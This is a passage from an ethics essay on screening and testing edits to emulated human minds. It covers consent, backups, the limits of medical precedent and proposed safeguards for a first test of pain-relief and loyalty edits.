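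Emma's treatment involves ten possible wrongs: her creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. Bradley and Saad see a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until someone resolves these problems, though they do not claim that an ethical approach is impossible. A good screen could spare someone like Emma some of the suffering and destruction caused by trial and error. It would not address her confinement or lack of a vote, and the full observation that helps operators check the screen would count as surveillance if she had not agreed to it.

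Chomanski asks whom an emulation would be vulnerable to. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child for Balthasar, but only with an implant that lets Balthasar change the child's personality or kill the child at the press of a button. Accepting would be permissible in a world where everyone always acts justly, but not in a world of sadists. In the real world, it depends on what will stop Balthasar from abusing his power, which screening does not measure.

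Licensing, monitoring and punishment might restrain operators, but Chomanski doubts that a single authority would be reliable, because its staff would have their own interests and gaps in knowledge. He also finds little solid evidence that ethics review boards protect the subjects of existing research. He suggests letting emulated people earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them. For emulated animals, which cannot sign contracts, he suggests letting outsiders sue on their behalf and keep part of the damages.

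The loyalty edit exposes a weakness in the market solution. A customer can punish a bad protector by leaving, but an operator who can edit the customer's loyalties can remove the wish to leave. Emulated people would need protection from such edits before they could rely on choosing their own protectors.

Screening can also make operators careless. An operator who reads "passed" as "safe" may watch the tests less closely or run more of them, even if most edits on the shortlist are harmful. Bradley and Saad note that Emma's makers have an incentive to prevent the appearance of suffering, which is not the same as preventing suffering. Yudkowsky argues in *Nonperson Predicates* that the model that best predicts a person may be detailed enough to be a person, in which case the screen itself could do harm.

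### Consent and backups

A phase 1 volunteer can ask questions, refuse and leave. Bradley and Saad find three problems with getting similar consent from Emma. She cannot agree to the process that creates her, her makers deceive her so thoroughly that her agreement would not be informed, and she changes so much that her agreement at one stage may not be valid at the next.

An emulated adult in pain who asks for an edit is in a better position, because that person already exists and can agree beforehand, provided the operator admits that nobody knows how often the screen passes harmful edits. Chomanski adds that if emulation preserves personal identity, people could arrange protection for their emulated lives before being scanned.

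Agreement given after an edit is weaker evidence because the edit may have produced it, and after a loyalty edit it is almost worthless. Before the edit, the person could name someone with the power to stop the test. If the operator plans to edit only a copy, the person should agree only if they are willing to wake up as that copy, because otherwise they are volunteering someone else.

Backups make some harms reversible. Live Science reports that it remains an open question whether an emulation may volunteer for a painful or lethal experiment and then return from a backup. Sandberg thinks losing only the memories since the last backup may be a "partial death", less bad than an ordinary one. Restoring a backup could undo lasting damage, but the suffering would still have happened, even if nobody remembered it. An operator could therefore use backups to argue that lasting damage, but not pain,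 should get a lower consequence rating in M15's table.

Bradley and Saad also point out that saving versions of Emma reduces wrongful destruction but increases wrongful creation, and they see no clear rule for when to save her or what eventually happens to the backups. An edited person who has lived for some weeks may not want an operator to replace them with an earlier version. Reversing the edit while the person keeps running would preserve those weeks, but the brain may have adapted to the edit in ways that changing the numbers back does not undo.

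### The case for and against relying on the precedent

If people are going to edit emulated minds anyway, the alternative to screening is trial and error on whole minds, as in Emma's story. A screen that works better than chance reduces the number of harmful tests for each acceptable edit found. Medicine used animal tests for decades without knowing their accuracy well, and few people would want to go back to giving volunteers untested drugs. An operator with a cut-out would also know its wiring exactly, which modellers of a liver or a tumour never do. On this view, the precedent only has to show that imperfect screens are worth using, not that this screen is accurate.

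The argument against the precedent is that medicine combines screening with other safeguards. Volunteers consent, trials begin small, regulators can stop them, and researchers use the results to correct their models. An emulation operator might have none of these safeguards, in which case the comparison with medicine would make an untested screen look more trustworthy than it is. Medicine also accepts risk because sick people need treatment. No emulated worker needs to be more loyal to an employer, so the right alternative to screening a loyalty edit is to leave the person alone.

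The opposing argument seems decisive for the loyalty edit and strong for the memory edit. The memory edit is an enhancement, and its worst failures depend on feedback that a partial model may miss. The precedent is most useful for a person who is already in pain, asks for relief and has no safer way to get it.

### Conditions for a first test

Even then, a pass should lead only to a small and closely watched test. No regulator has set rules for one, but phase 1 trials and the problems above suggest these conditions:

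1. The edit is for the person's own benefit, and the person has agreed to it knowing that the screen has never faced a real edit.
2. The harms that the operator most fears would begin in circuits that the partial model contains.
3. The model reproduces the relevant evidence from disease, surgery and animals, and every version of it that fits the data passes the edit.
4. The operator deposits a dated copy of the predictions with an outside body before the run.
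5. The person and an independent monitor can each stop the test, and the operator can do so only to end it early, never to overrule them and continue.
6. The run stops automatically if activity in any region leaves the range seen before the edit, or differs from the prediction by more than a set amount.
7. The operator has the means to care for the person if the edit goes wrong and a backup does not solve the problem.

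The emulation's speed also needs a limit. Linssen and Koene note that, with enough computing power, an emulation could run many times faster than real time. If it ran at 1,000 times normal speed and an operator took an hour to notice a problem, the emulated person would experience that problem for about six weeks. The first runs should be slower than real time, with frequent pauses, which doctors can't arrange for volunteers in a phase 1 trial.

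For the pain edit, the operator might lower the gain by 1% and run the person for one subjective minute, then compare the recordings with the predictions and ask how the person feels. If all is well, the next runs could last an hour, a day and then two weeks, because some harms take time to appear, as those of BIA 10-2474 did. The operator would lower the gain by another 1% only after the longest run had gone as predicted, and would stop once the person had enough relief.
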